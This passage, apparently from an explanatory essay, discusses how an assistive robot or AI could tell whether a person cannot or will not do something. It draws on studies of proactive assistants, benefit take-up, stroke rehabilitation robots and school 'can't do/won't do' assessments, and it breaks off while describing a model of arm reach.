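Refusals also depend on timing. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 programmers for five working days, during which an assistant made 229 offers to improve their code. The programmers took up 52% of offers that came just after they saved a finished piece of work, but 31% of those that came after they rejected an AI edit. The assistant recorded whether they engaged with an offer, dismissed it or ignored it, but not why. In earlier interviews, programmers said they often declined because they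 were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers opened 459 of 1,100 suggestions, and they ignored suggestions when they already knew what to write next.

Some people are not ready to answer when they are offered an option. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) lets its simulated users look for more information before they decide. With the most successful assistant, these users accepted 72% of proposals straight away and rejected 8%, so about a fifth got neither answer at first. If a robot offers pickles before the person has decided what to have for lunch, "not now" is not much evidence about whether the person wants pickles.

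At least one project, *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), has recorded people's reasons systematically. Nineteen computer scientists chose among an AI research assistant's proposals for improving a report and explained each choice. From their 8,103 choices, the team identified 15 kinds of reason for rejecting a proposal. The most common was that it would narrow the report too much, and only 19 rejections cited the system's limitations. Language models predicted the choices poorly until they were given the same person's earlier ones. Earlier choices are still an imperfect guide, because participants later disagreed with some of their own as their goals changed. The participants had also agreed to give reasons as paid work, whereas a person at home would soon tire of explaining each refusal.

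People sometimes volunteer a reason when they refuse an option. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) studied 12 graduate students who spent two weeks with PITCH, a chatbot that suggested things like breaks and exercise. The students explained their situation in 39% of their refusals. One student objected to breaks because they disliked interrupting their work, which is a "will not". Another, while discussing plans for a walk, mentioned disabilities that made strenuous activity hard, which is close to a "cannot". An assistant that logs only yes or no would lose this distinction.

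*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier assistant that used people's accept-or-reject judgements to learn when to offer help. The paper's own system sorts users' preferences into five categories: timing, which tasks matter most, how much control the user keeps, communication style, and setting. These categories are more informative than a yes or no, but none covers whether the person can do the task alone. An assistant that explained refusals only in these terms would treat an inability as a preference, like the robot that inferred its user liked spilling coffee.

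### When yes means little

People may accept an offer to be polite. Students in the PITCH study seemed to avoid saying no. On average, 2.5% of their turns in a conversation were refusals, while 24% were messages they left unanswered. A message is easier to ignore than a robot standing there holding a jar.

Suppose people who would have refused a jar say yes half the time to be polite. In the model, if A, B and C are equally likely beforehand, the chance that someone who accepts is B, who does not want the jar, rises from 13% to 25%. A refusal is as informative as before, because politeness halves everyone's refusals. A polite person's "no" is therefore better evidence than their "yes". The robot can also check whether the jar gets opened.

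Defaults cause a related problem, because going along with something takes less effort than objecting. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals about how to proceed that chatbots made in real conversations. Users explicitly agreed to 7% and accepted another 2% with limits. In 41% of cases, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying they agreed. A system that counted all three groups as acceptances would report an acceptance rate of about 50%, mostly from users who never said yes. Some of them surely liked the proposal, but the record does not show how many.

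A robot that acts without asking relies entirely on the default. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) develop household robots that predict what a person will need and provide it unprompted. They recognise that the person may enjoy doing a task, and that undoing a wrong action takes work. When they tested earlier methods on a simulated person who adapted to the robot, some created more work than they saved. If a robot like this puts a jar on the counter every morning and the person doesn't put it back, the robot might take that as approval, even if the person cannot reach the shelf.

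The wording of an offer can also suggest the answer. "You'd like some pickles, wouldn't you?" makes it awkward to refuse, and "You can't reach those, can you?" invites the person either to agree that they are unable or to take offence. Pressing people may make them both comply and refuse more often. In PITCH, a fixed version was compared with one that promoted a different specific goal each day and often kept pushing it after a student had given a reason not to. Students complied more often with the more persistent version (10.5% of turns against 6.6%), but also refused more often (3.7% against 1.2%). The two versions also differed in their topics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. A robot could test that effect by alternating between "Shall I get the pickles down?" and "Shall I leave the pickles where they are?" Someone who says yes to both is probably just being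 agreeable.

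## What does making an action easier show?

People sometimes accept a jar to be polite, but few would fetch one from a high shelf for that reason. So a robot can make the jars easier to get instead of offering them, perhaps by lowering the shelf a little, and see whether the person starts taking them. If the person tries more often, the effort of trying was part of what held them back. The increase doesn't show whether they can succeed or how much they want the jars, since A, B and C all went from trying on 10% of days to 23% in the model.

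The extra attempts are more useful than the rise itself, because the robot can see how each one ends. At 23%, the person makes about seven attempts a month, compared with three before. A succeeds in about one attempt in ten, while B and C succeed in about nine in ten. If the robot treats four or more successes out of seven as a sign of ability, it misjudges each of them about three times in a thousand. This test works if making the action easier saves effort without changing the chance of success, but few real changes to a kitchen do that.

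### Saving effort and raising the chance of success

*A pilot study into reaching performance after severe to moderate stroke* describes a robot that holds a patient's upper arm, weighs it with built-in sensors and then pushes up hard enough to make it feel weightless. The same support saves effort for a patient who can lift the arm but tires quickly, and lets a patient who is too weak to lift it make a movement that was impossible before.

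In the model, raising the perceived chance of success, q, has more effect the more the person wants the result. Suppose that lowering the shelf saves everyone one unit of effort and also raises A's chance from 0.1 to 0.9, the same as B's and C's. A now tries on 99% of days, and B and C on 23%. The same change takes someone who can't reach the jars and doesn't want them (q = 0.1, u = −1, k = 2.1) from trying on 10% of days to only 12%, because a better chance of getting pickles does not attract a person who dislikes them.

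A large rise in attempts after a shelf is lowered therefore suggests that the person wanted the jars but could not reach them, or thought they could not. However, their successes at the new height don't show what they could do at the old one. If a change only saves effort, successes still show what the person can do unaided, but a rise in attempts is little evidence of what they want.

### Letters, phone calls and application forms

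Economists have tested the effect of making paperwork easier for thousands of people. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who were not enrolled in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans pay for food. They probably qualified, because all of them were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. SNAP is worth about $1,500 a year to eligible older people, but only 42% of them were enrolled in 2012.

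The experiment randomly divided 31,888 people into three groups. The first received nothing. The second received a letter telling them that they probably qualified and giving a state agency number to call. Those who had not called after eight weeks received a reminder postcard. The third group received almost the same letter and postcard, but the number belonged to Benefits Data Trust, a not-for-profit. Its staff estimated callers' benefits, filled in their applications and helped with the documents. The table gives the main comparison, which leaves out people who received some variant letters.

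| | Nothing | Information | Information and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,630 | 5,314 | 10,629 |
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied within nine months | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Applied, among callers | – | 31% | 60% |
| Enrolled within nine months | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Rejected, among applicants | 23% | 27% | 26% |

If neither the letter nor the help put anyone off, we can divide a typical 100 of these people by what they needed in order to apply. About 8 apply without any prompting. Another 7 apply once they get the letter, so they could manage the form and thought it worth the trouble, but had not known they qualified, had forgotten, or had underestimated the benefit. Forgetting seems to have played some part, because leaving out the postcard cut enrolment from 11.2% to 9.2%. Another 9 apply only if someone helps them, and the remaining 76 do not apply at all.

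The 9 who need help are the hardest to classify. They had the same letter as the others, so lack of information does not explain why they held back. They may have been unable to manage the form, or able to but put off by the bother. If people had been filling in the form badly, help should have reduced the share of applications that failed, but that share barely differed between the groups. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo take this as a sign that help mainly made people more willing to apply, though they add that it may also have attracted weaker applicants, which would hide any improvement. Compared with the first group, a larger share of the rejections in the group that got help came from people who withdrew or missed an appointment, and a smaller share from people who turned out to be ineligible. Rejections can also miss inability altogether, because someone who knows they can't manage a form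 will probably never send one in.

Besides making it easier to apply, the help let callers learn roughly how much they would receive, which for some was only the minimum of $16 a month. This may be why 40% of callers did not apply even with someone ready to fill in the form.

Most of the 76 never called, although fewer than 1% of the letters came back undelivered. They may have thrown the letter away unopened, assumed that they did not qualify, or not wanted the benefit. Since they had to call to get help, the experiment cannot show how help would have affected them. They were sicker than the callers and appeared poorer, so an assistant that took their silence for unwillingness could give up on the people with the most to gain.

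The people who did respond had less to gain. People who enrolled without any prompting received $146 a month on average. The averages in the other two groups were $115 and $101, which implies that the people brought in by the letter or the help received only about $80. This fits the model, in which someone who badly wants a thing and still doesn't try must face a large obstacle, so making the action a little easier may not be enough. The needier people also seem to have underestimated the benefit more. In either case, if a person still doesn't act when the action becomes a little easier, that is only weak evidence that they don't want the result.

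Information had less effect in an earlier experiment by Bettinger and colleagues (2012), which Finkelstein and Notowidigdo use for comparison. Telling the families of low-income students in their last year of high school about financial aid and nearby colleges had no detectable effect. When families also got help with a simplified application for aid, college enrolment rose by 8 percentage points, or about a quarter. This suggests that the form was a bigger obstacle than a lack of information, though again the comparison cannot separate families who could not complete the form from those who kept putting it off. It is better evidence of what the students wanted. An easier form is not in itself a reason to go to college, so those who enrolled because of the help presumably wanted to go.

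A household robot has only one person to study, so it cannot compare three groups. It can still take the same steps in order, first mentioning the jars, then waiting a week or two before lowering the shelf. If it does both on the same day, it will not be able to tell which one changed the person's behavior.

### Effort and success in choosing an arm

Neither field experiment measured how hard the form was for each applicant. Studies of reaching can measure difficulty for each person, because researchers can record how much work a movement takes and how often it succeeds.

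Schweighofer, Gordon and colleagues (2015), in *Effort, success, and nonuse determine arm choice*, first told right-handed people which hand to use for each of a set of targets, to estimate the effort and the chance of success for each arm. The participants then reached for the same targets with whichever hand they liked. Expected effort and expected success both helped to predict their choices, as in the logit model of the jars. The arm they had used just before also helped to predict their choices, but it is not included in that model.

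A second experiment increased the effort of using one arm. In *Different strategy of hand choice after learning of constant and incremental dynamical perturbation* (2014), Habagishi, Kasuga and colleagues put healthy young adults in a robotic frame that resisted movements of the dominant arm and left the other arm free. In tests where they could use either hand, the 16 participants included in the analysis made 62% of their reaches with the dominant arm before the resistance began. This fell to 33% as soon as it began, was still only 37% by the last test with resistance, and returned to 61% once the resistance was gone. Under resistance, the dominant arm became slightly slower but no less accurate. Someone who saw only which arm people used might have thought the dominant one was injured, but it could still do the task and people were avoiding the extra work.

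In *Perceived effort affects choice of limb and reaction time of movements* (2021), a virtual-reality display made reaching easier for one arm by exaggerating its movements, so a smaller movement was enough to reach the target. People chose that arm more often and started moving sooner. A robot could use reaction time too, by checking whether the person hesitates less in front of the lower shelf.

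For stroke patients, the same trick can also raise the chance of success, because it brings targets within range of an arm that moves only a little. In *Counteracting learned non-use in chronic stroke patients with reinforcement-induced movement therapy*, patients used the weak arm more while the display exaggerated its movements. A control group without the exaggeration also used the weak arm slightly more, but that increase could be chance. In *The visual amplification of goal-oriented movements counteracts acquired non-use in hemiparetic stroke patients*, use of the weak arm was about 4% above chance on the reach after a success and 6% below on the reach after a failure. The effects are small, but they suggest that patients respond to how well the arm works as well as to how tiring it is.

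Someone acting from habit may ignore an easier option, such as a lower shelf, even though they could reach it and want what is on it. *Effort, success, and side of lesion determine arm choice in individuals with chronic stroke* (2022) varied time limits to change how likely a reach was to succeed, and found that expected effort predicted which arm patients chose. But an earlier preprint by the same team, *Arm choice post-stroke is habitual rather than optimal* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2020), concluded that patients with a weak right arm choose largely out of habit. *Use of the non-paretic arm reflects a habitual behaviour in chronic stroke* (Sporn, Bonyadi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 30 patients, reached a similar conclusion about the stronger arm.

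Together, these studies show that effort affects choice even when success is not in doubt, and that success matters too. They don't establish which matters more. The studies concern a choice between two arms, while a person in a kitchen can also choose to do nothing.

### Lowering the cost in steps

A robot can also reduce the effort a little each week, without changing the chance of success, and note how much effort remains when the person tries on half of all days. The log-odds of trying are then zero, so the remaining effort equals q × u, the value of an attempt to the person before subtracting the effort. C reaches this point when the effort has fallen from 4 to 1.8, and A when it has fallen from 3 to 0.8. B never reaches it, and would try on only 29% of days even if the effort were zero.

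The starting level thus distinguishes B from the other two, but in general it doesn't show whether a person lacks ability or desire. A level of 0.8 could come from a one-in-ten chance of getting something worth 8, or a nine-in-ten chance of getting something worth slightly less than 1. To tell these apart, the robot would also have to make success certain. If it removed all the effort too, the test would be the same as offering the person a jar.

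Lowering a real shelf both reduces the effort of reaching it and raises the chance of success, but the pattern of attempts as the shelf comes down may help show which change mattered. If someone ignores the jars at 190, 180 and 170 centimetres but takes one almost every day at 160, a stiff shoulder probably kept them from reaching the higher shelves. If effort were the obstacle, attempts would more likely increase a little at each height. The pattern is only suggestive, because a person who always picks the better option, however small the difference, would also switch suddenly even if effort were the only obstacle.

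*What makes a reach movement effortful?* demonstrates a careful way to find such a level. Participants made two reaching movements against resistance, then repeated whichever had felt easier. One movement always had the same resistance, while a program adjusted the other from trial to trial until the two felt equally effortful. Because participants had to repeat the movement they picked, a careless answer meant extra work. However, each comparison took three movements, which is a lot for someone with a bad shoulder.

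The level may also depend on how the robot reached it. Habagishi and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same participants, but increased the resistance a little with each training movement. The resistance ended at the same strength as in the abrupt version, but participants used the dominant arm for 27% of reaches, compared with 37% in the abrupt version. The experiment raised the resistance, so we don't know whether gradually making an action easier has a similar effect. A robot could check by lowering the shelf until the person starts taking jars, then raising it until they stop. If the two heights differ a lot, neither is a reliable measure of what the person can do.

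### Robots that assist only as needed

Many rehabilitation robots adjust their help from one movement to the next. Under the *assist-as-needed* principle, a robot gives the least help the patient needs to complete the movement. The amount of help it gives may measure what the patient cannot do, depending on how the robot makes the adjustment.

Suppose that lifting an arm takes 10 units of force, and that the patient can supply only 4, so the robot supplies 6. The movement looks perfect, but it would look just as good if the patient could supply all 10 and had eased off because the robot was doing the work. If the robot changes its help only when it detects an error, it keeps supplying 6 units in both cases and records each lift as a success.

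A common solution is to make the robot "forget" some of its help each time. Suppose it keeps 90% of its previous force and adds 0.4 units for every unit by which the last movement fell short. If the patient goes on supplying 4, the help settles at 4.8, and each movement falls short by 1.2. A patient who can push harder may do so, and if they work up to 10, the help fades to zero. Forgetting therefore helps test whether a patient can do more, because one who holds back now sees a worse result. But it doesn't test ability alone, since a patient who doesn't mind falling slightly short looks the same as one who can do no better.

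Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind by looking for the best compromise between reducing the person's errors and limiting the robot's force. They tested it on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill, using a robot that pushed the left leg upwards to imitate an impairment. According to their analysis, the robot has to withdraw its help faster than the person learns, or the person will come to rely on it. At first, ordinary variation between steps kept the robot helping. When they programmed the robot to ignore this variation, its help faded to zero, as it should for people who could learn the task.

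*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a similar result with stroke patients. The patients let a robot do most of the lifting of their arm when its control program had no "forgetting", a gradual reduction in help. Once forgetting was added, they put in more effort and the robot's help came to match how impaired they were, though errors were slightly larger. Those errors are worth accepting for an assistant trying to learn what someone can do.

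An agent can also measure the person's contribution directly. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking*, built a robot with force sensors that sets how much it helps separately from how it responds to the user's force. They simulated a user whose contribution dropped to 45%. The human share of the work came out at 0.28 with the new controller, but at 0.60 and 0.54 with two older ones, which largely hid the drop. The sensors measure how hard someone is pushing, but fatigue, pain or boredom could each cause the same drop.

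A steady level of help also doesn't show that a person is doing all they can. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* reports that a robot's help in making movements smoother did not increase over five trials with two patients, and concludes that the patients stayed equally active. That is reasonable, but a patient who held back by the same amount throughout would have produced the same result. The robot could also help with the size and speed of the movements, but it never did because both patients reached the targets without that help. Reaching them unaided is better evidence of what the patients were able to do.

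A kitchen robot that steadies every jar from below has the same difficulty, because it never sees what would happen if it let go. It could first stop supporting a light plastic jar on a low shelf, where a drop would do little harm.

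## What does rewarding an attempt show?

Withdrawing some of a robot's support tests a person's ability only if they choose to push harder, and a reward gives them a reason to. For example, the robot might offer to do the evening's washing-up if the person takes down a jar of pickles without help. If they do, they can reach the shelf, at least on a good day, and something other than a stiff shoulder kept them away from it for a month. They may still not want the pickles, since they may have fetched the jar only to avoid washing up. If they leave the jar where it is, the robot learns much less, because they may be unable to reach it or may not mind washing up.

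### The "can't do/won't do" assessment

School psychologists use rewards like this with children who don't finish their work. A child who hands in a half-empty page of sums may not know how to do them, or may prefer to doodle. Psychologists call the first a skill deficit and the second a performance deficit, roughly inability and unwillingness. Kane (2020), in *Training Teachers to Differentiate Instruction to Address Work Completion Problems in Math*, traces the distinction to 1969 research on social learning and a simple test for it to 1997.

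The tester gives the child a short arithmetic worksheet and records the score as a baseline. The tester then offers a reward for beating that score on a second worksheet of similar difficulty. If the score jumps, the child could probably do the sums all along, and a reward for finished work may be all the help they need. If it hardly changes, the child probably needs teaching.

Rewarding an attempt is a useful test only if the child wants the reward, so Kane suggests having the child rank possible rewards. The tester lays out cards naming the rewards, asks which one the child would most like to work for, removes that card and asks again until one is left. Repeating this on other days gives a fairly stable ranking.

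The tester also has to decide how much the score must rise to count. Healey, in *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, a practice sheet from Utah, sets the threshold at 15%. A smaller rise indicates a lack of skill. A rise of at least 15% indicates a lack of motivation, and a lack of skill as well if the score stays below the cut-off for the child's class. Duhon and colleagues (2004), whose experiment Kane describes, set the target at 50% above the baseline. The two rules can disagree about the same child, as Healey's three worked examples show. In the examples, each child starts at 50 and the cut-off is 77.

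| Score with reward | Rise | Missing, by the 15% rule | Missing, by the 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10% | Skill | Skill |
| 65 | 30% | Skill and motivation | Skill |
| 80 | 60% | Motivation | Motivation |

Healey cites no evidence for the 15%, and a rise of that size may have nothing to do with the reward. *Curriculum-based measures of computational skills* (2007) tested 90 primary-school pupils in maths on three consecutive days. They scored about three fewer correct digits a minute on the first day than they did later. Once the test was familiar, a reward made no significant difference on average, though a few pupils may have responded to it. For a child who starts at 20 correct digits a minute, three more is a rise of 15%, so a tester using the rule could conclude that a child lacked motivation when the child had only got used to the test. The tester could easily guard against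 this by giving a second worksheet without a reward and using that score as the baseline.

Percentages are also unreliable when the baseline is low. A child who scores 4 needs less than one extra digit to pass the 15% mark. The person in the kitchen has a baseline of zero, so the percentage is undefined. The robot would have to count attempts and successes over several days with and without the reward.

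### Does the result predict what helps?

If the assessment works, children who respond to the reward should later do best with rewards, and the others with teaching. Duhon and colleagues tested this with four pupils whose schoolwork was poor, two of whom reached the 50% target. All four then alternated between sessions with only a reward and sessions with only instruction, which included practice beforehand and help with the work. The two who had reached the target did better with the reward, and the other two did better with instruction. The assessment therefore predicted the better approach for all four pupils, but random guessing would also do so one time in 16.

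Gilbertson, Witt and colleagues (2008), in *Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions*, also assessed four pupils. All four did better with a reward and instruction together than with a reward alone. They then received both, and their maths and attention improved. Instruction evidently helped each of them, but some may also not have been trying their hardest, since a child can lack both skill and interest.

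The most detailed evidence comes from a University of Kansas study of toddlers, *The Role of Assessment in Identifying Effective Teaching Interventions* (Hafen, 2013). It covered eight children aged 16 to 26 months and 23 tasks, such as completing a puzzle or picking out an owl from three animals, in sessions of ten trials. Hafen started without rewards or hints. In the next stage, Hafen rewarded correct answers with praise and a snack or toy, and mixed in some easy tasks. If that was not enough, Hafen replaced the rewards with hints, such as demonstrating the answer or moving the right piece closer, and finally used rewards and hints together. Hafen also went back to an earlier stage to test whether the improvement depended on the change.

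Hafen found that rewards, hints or both worked for 20 of the 23 tasks. Rewards alone were enough for three tasks and hints alone for six. Nine needed both, and two needed both at first but later only rewards. A tester who expected "won't do" to be the usual explanation would have been wrong about most of these tasks, though toddlers presumably lack more skills than schoolchildren do.

These results took between 17 and 70 sessions per task. Hafen then checked whether the first session of each stage alone would have led a tester to the same conclusion as the full analysis, and it did for only nine of the 20 tasks. This comparison may slightly underestimate the shorter method, because a tester using it would have chosen some of the later stages differently. A second study, with three toddlers, therefore ran both short and long assessments. The short one took 27 minutes on average and correctly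 predicted what would and would not work later in three of six cases. The longest took 81 minutes and was right in six of eight. The samples are very small, but the results give little reason to trust a single rewarded session.

Hafen also points out that rewards can teach. If only the right animal earns a biscuit, a child may learn which one is the owl, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the child already knew. The timing of the improvement can help tell prior knowledge from learning. A girl named Beth improved at a sorting task as soon as the rewards began, which suggests that she already knew how to do it. A boy named Eric improved gradually at a puzzle under the same conditions, which looks more like learning. Hints can cause the opposite mistake. They reduce the effort a task takes as well as making it easier to understand, so a child who didn't want to make the effort may look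 like one who didn't know how.

Even a correct result may not lead to better help. Kane trained three teachers to interpret the assessment for one pupil each. The teachers immediately gave more instruction, but they used rewards inconsistently, and the pupils' work did not generally improve by a significant amount.

### Surprise pay for a test

A reward that arrives without warning gives people no time to learn. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) used one to test whether American students do badly on international tests partly because they don't try. They gave 447 tenth-graders in the United States and 280 in Shanghai 25 maths questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, a randomly chosen half of the American students received an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills, from which they would lose a dollar for each question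 they got wrong or left blank. In Shanghai, the paid students received a roughly equivalent sum in renminbi.

The money raised American scores by about one and a half questions. The paid students attempted more questions, especially towards the end, and were more likely to get them right. They could not have learned any maths between opening the envelope and starting the test, so they must already have had the ability. Shanghai students scored about the same with and without pay. The published version, Gneezy and colleagues (2019), covers a fourth Shanghai school and reports the same contrast.

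Without the experiment, a researcher could only have looked for signs of low effort, such as blank answers and very quick guesses. Gneezy and colleagues explain that these signs are ambiguous because a student may guess quickly out of indifference or because they have no idea how to do the question. The robot has the same difficulty with the untouched shelf, and randomly assigning payment avoids it.

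Without pay, the groups of American students averaged from 6 to 19 correct answers. Every group did better with pay, but the stronger groups gained more. This fits the model of the jars, because a dollar for each correct answer is a small success bonus, and the stronger students were more likely to earn it. The weaker students may also have had less unused ability to show.

The Shanghai result is harder to interpret. Gneezy and colleagues think these students were already trying about as hard as they could. The test was not simply too easy for them, because the largest gain in Shanghai was at the highest-performing school. But the money may have meant less to them. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues reported a cultural difference of this kind in their 2024 paper *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures* (Western, educated, industrialised,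 rich and democratic ones). When pay doesn't improve someone's result, we can't tell whether they were already doing their best or just weren't interested in the money.

Most of the gap between the countries remained after the payments. According to The Hechinger Report, Shanghai students got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans. Sally Sadoff, one of the economists, attributed the gap to "some combination of ability and motivation". Gneezy and colleagues estimate that similar effort on the real PISA would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 maths rankings. But the experiment compares groups, so it does not identify which American students had been holding back.

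A household robot should likewise announce its reward only shortly before the attempt. In Coshocton, Ohio, schools offered younger children up to $100 at the end of the year for doing well on state exams. Viadero (2008) reports in *Students in Cash-Incentives Study Score Higher in Math* that maths scores rose but reading scores did not. The children had months to prepare, so the better maths scores don't show what they could have done at the start. A distant reward may also fail to motivate people who could earn it. According to a University of Chicago release, *Immediate rewards for good scores can boost student performance* (2012), students struggle to connect their effort with a payoff that comes much later. If the robot promises on Monday to do the washing-up on Saturday, the person's response may depend more on their patience than on what their shoulder can do.

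### Stroke patients playing for points

Rewards and time pressure together can reveal a habit. Sporn and colleagues studied 30 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier and whose weaker arms averaged 29 out of 54 on a clinical test. Each sat in a robotic frame that supported the weight of both arms but did not move them. Two targets appeared, one 2 cm in front of each hand. A target marked X was worth 20 points and one marked O was worth 10. Each hand could reach only the target in front of it, so choosing a target meant choosing an arm.

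The patients made 48 choices without a time limit and then 48 more under instructions to decide fast. To keep up the pressure, the program gave no points for some of the second 48, however quickly the patient moved.

When patients earned ten extra points for using their weaker arm and had no time limit, they used the stronger arm in only about 2% of trials. They could evidently make the movement with the weaker arm, and the extra points were enough to make them choose it. Under time pressure, they used the stronger arm in about 22% of these trials, even though it still earned them fewer points.

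Haste does not seem to have simply made the patients careless, because they did not make significantly more of the opposite mistake, using the weaker arm when the stronger one offered a larger reward. Speed does not clearly explain their choices either, since both arms took about the same time to start moving. Patients who were losing confidence in the weaker arm might have switched to the stronger one after a failed trial, but they were not significantly more likely to do so. Sporn and colleagues conclude that using the stronger arm is partly a habit, which takes over when patients have no time to think. Several patients said they favoured the stronger arm when "life gets busy".

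Fatigue or recent practice may have contributed to the increase, because the fast trials always came second, after a test in which patients joined up numbered targets with the stronger arm. Even in a hurry, the patients chose the weaker arm in nearly four out of five trials where it earned a larger reward. A supported movement of 2 cm is far easier than lifting a jar from a high shelf, and the study excluded people whose pain limited what they could do. The results show that these patients could and would use the weaker arm for an easy reach, but they are much weaker evidence of how useful the arm was at home.

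For an assistant, the comparison between slow and fast choices may be the most useful part. Someone might take a jar down for a reward on a quiet Sunday and still go straight to the fridge on a hectic weekday. A robot that tested only on Sundays would see that the person could take the jar down, and might conclude that they just didn't want pickles on weekdays. School psychologists meet a similar problem with children who can do a task in a quiet room but not amid distractions. A speaker at a school-psychology talk (MASP, 2023) doubted that "can't do" and "won't do" were useful categories for such children.

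The help would differ too, since someone with a habit may need neither training nor payment. Sporn and colleagues suggest having patients rehearse a plan such as "If I reach for a cup, I will use my paretic arm" (the weaker one). A robot could support such a plan by reminding the person when they start making lunch.

### When a reward changes nothing

Success when a reward is offered is usually good evidence that a person is able, but no change in behavior is weaker evidence that they are unable. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the person can reach the jars. A person who can reach them takes one down for the reward 60% of the time, and a person who can't reach them gets one down by luck 5% of the time. If a jar comes down, the probability that the person is able rises to 92%. If no jar comes down, the probability that they are unable rises to only 70%. If the reward were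 tempting enough for 90% of able people to act on it, the same lack of response would raise that probability to about 90%. So the robot needs to know how attractive the reward is before it can learn much from a lack of response.

When a reward doesn't improve someone's performance, the agent often won't know whether the person can't do better or doesn't want the reward. Galvin worked with eight fourth- and fifth-graders whose maths was well below that of their classmates. For two weeks they took weekly tests without a reward, and for the next two weeks they could earn tokens by beating their scores. The tokens made no significant difference. The children may have been doing all they could, or they may not have cared about tokens.

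The robot could separate these explanations by offering the same reward for something the person can certainly do, such as taking a tin from the counter. If they won't do that for a night off from washing up, the reward is too small, or they don't believe the robot will keep its promise. If they take the tin at once but still leave the jar, the reward is less likely to be the problem, though the jar may take more effort than the tin.

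Self-doubt is harder to rule out, because a larger success bonus barely motivates someone who is sure of failing. In the school assessment, a child who thinks the target is hopeless may not try, and the tester will record a lack of skill. A reward for reaching a target can even make people do worse. *Performance Incentives in Education* (2025) describes a field experiment that paid university students for achieving particular course grades. The payments lowered performance, especially among low-ability students who had been assigned high goals. Letting students choose their own goals partly reduced the harm.

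The jar model cannot produce this result because it leaves out discouragement. Because of discouragement, a robot that starts with a generous offer for the highest shelf might get a worse response than one that lets the person choose the shelf.

Anxiety could also hide an ability. Someone who reaches steadily when alone might fumble when a robot is watching and a reward depends on the outcome. This person does try, so the robot could compare their rewarded attempts with any unrewarded ones it has seen. If the rewarded attempts fail more often, the reward itself may be making the person perform worse.

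A person may be unable to do something for several different reasons. *Using Direct and Indirect Functional Assessments* (Elliott, Zawoyski and Ayres, 2023) uses a list of five reasons why children fail at schoolwork: the child doesn't want to do the task, hasn't practised enough, hasn't had enough help, learned it in a different form, or finds it too hard. A reward addresses only the first. If it fails, the tester knows to look at the other four but not which one applies.

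Elliott and colleagues developed a checklist for narrowing these down, based on interviews, school records and watching the child work. The interviews took 15 to 30 minutes per person. They tried the checklist with four participants, and the help it recommended worked best for three. The person in the kitchen may also have relatives or carers who remember when that person last used the top shelf, and asking them might save the robot several days of offering rewards.

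### Paying for success or for trying

The school assessment, the envelopes of dollars and the points game all rewarded results. The robot could instead reward any honest attempt, whether or not the jar comes down.

The difference matters most for someone who wrongly doubts themselves, such as a person who has A's wishes and low expectations but would succeed nine times in ten. The table shows what the robot would see over 30 days with a reward worth 3 if nobody's expectations changed.

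| Person | Success bonus: attempts | Success bonus: jars | Reward for trying: attempts | Reward for trying: jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cannot) | 4 | 0 or 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Wrongly doubts themselves | 4 | 3 or 4 | 21 | 19 |
| C (not worth the effort) | 19 | 17 | 21 | 19 |

The number of attempts separates C from the other two only under the success bonus. Under the reward for trying, the outcomes quickly show who is able. The success bonus would also show this eventually, since the person who doubts themselves brings down most of the jars they try for. But they try so seldom that the robot might wait a week for the first attempt. In practice, getting a jar or two down would raise that person's expectations, and they would try more often under either reward.

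Rewarding attempts takes more work from the robot. It would do A's washing-up on 21 evenings, and two jars would come down, whereas under the success bonus it would do the washing-up once at most. The robot also has to decide what counts as trying. Someone who wants an evening off could touch the edge of the shelf and claim the reward, and the robot might record a failed attempt by a person who could easily have succeeded. A success bonus can't be claimed this way. A reward for trying can also tempt people into attempts they have good reason to avoid, which is a serious objection if the person expects to fall. Either kind of reward may weaken the person's motivation once the robot stops offering it.

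Rewarding both the attempt and the result avoids some of these problems. The robot could wash one pan if the person tries properly to reach a shelf they consider safe, and do all the washing-up if they get the jar to the table. Someone who doubts they can do it then has a reason to try, and the larger reward gives someone who finds the stretch tiring a reason to finish.

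## What does a direct test of skill show?

A robot can ask the person to show it what they can do, instead of rewarding an attempt. It might hold a marker level with the top shelf and ask the person to touch it. The test doesn't involve pickles, so it doesn't matter whether the person likes them, and a touch shows that they can reach that high. A miss is harder to interpret, because the person may not have been trying. They may be tired of being tested, embarrassed, or worried about hurting their shoulder.

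### Finding the edge of someone's reach

A single reach gives the robot information about only one spot. An arm can take up far too many positions to test them all, and every request takes the person some effort. In *Knowing When Not to Help*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a robot that estimates the whole range of a person's right arm from a few requests.

Their model describes each arm position by four angles, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. It gives every position a number, f, which is positive if the person can get their arm there and negative if they can't. The simplest version sets a lower and an upper limit for each joint separately. But how far one joint can move may depend on the position of another. For example, someone may be able to straighten their elbow with the arm low but not with it raised. The model therefore also makes 30 local adjustments, which remove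 positions from the basic range or add to it.

The robot starts with many simulated arms. Each has its own f and a weight, which is the probability that the person's arm is like that one. The robot asks the person to move to a position and records only whether they got there. For each simulated arm, the model sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^(−f/γ)). The chance is close to 1 well inside the arm's range, close to 0 well outside it, and a half at the edge. The constant γ sets how gradually the chance changes across the edge.

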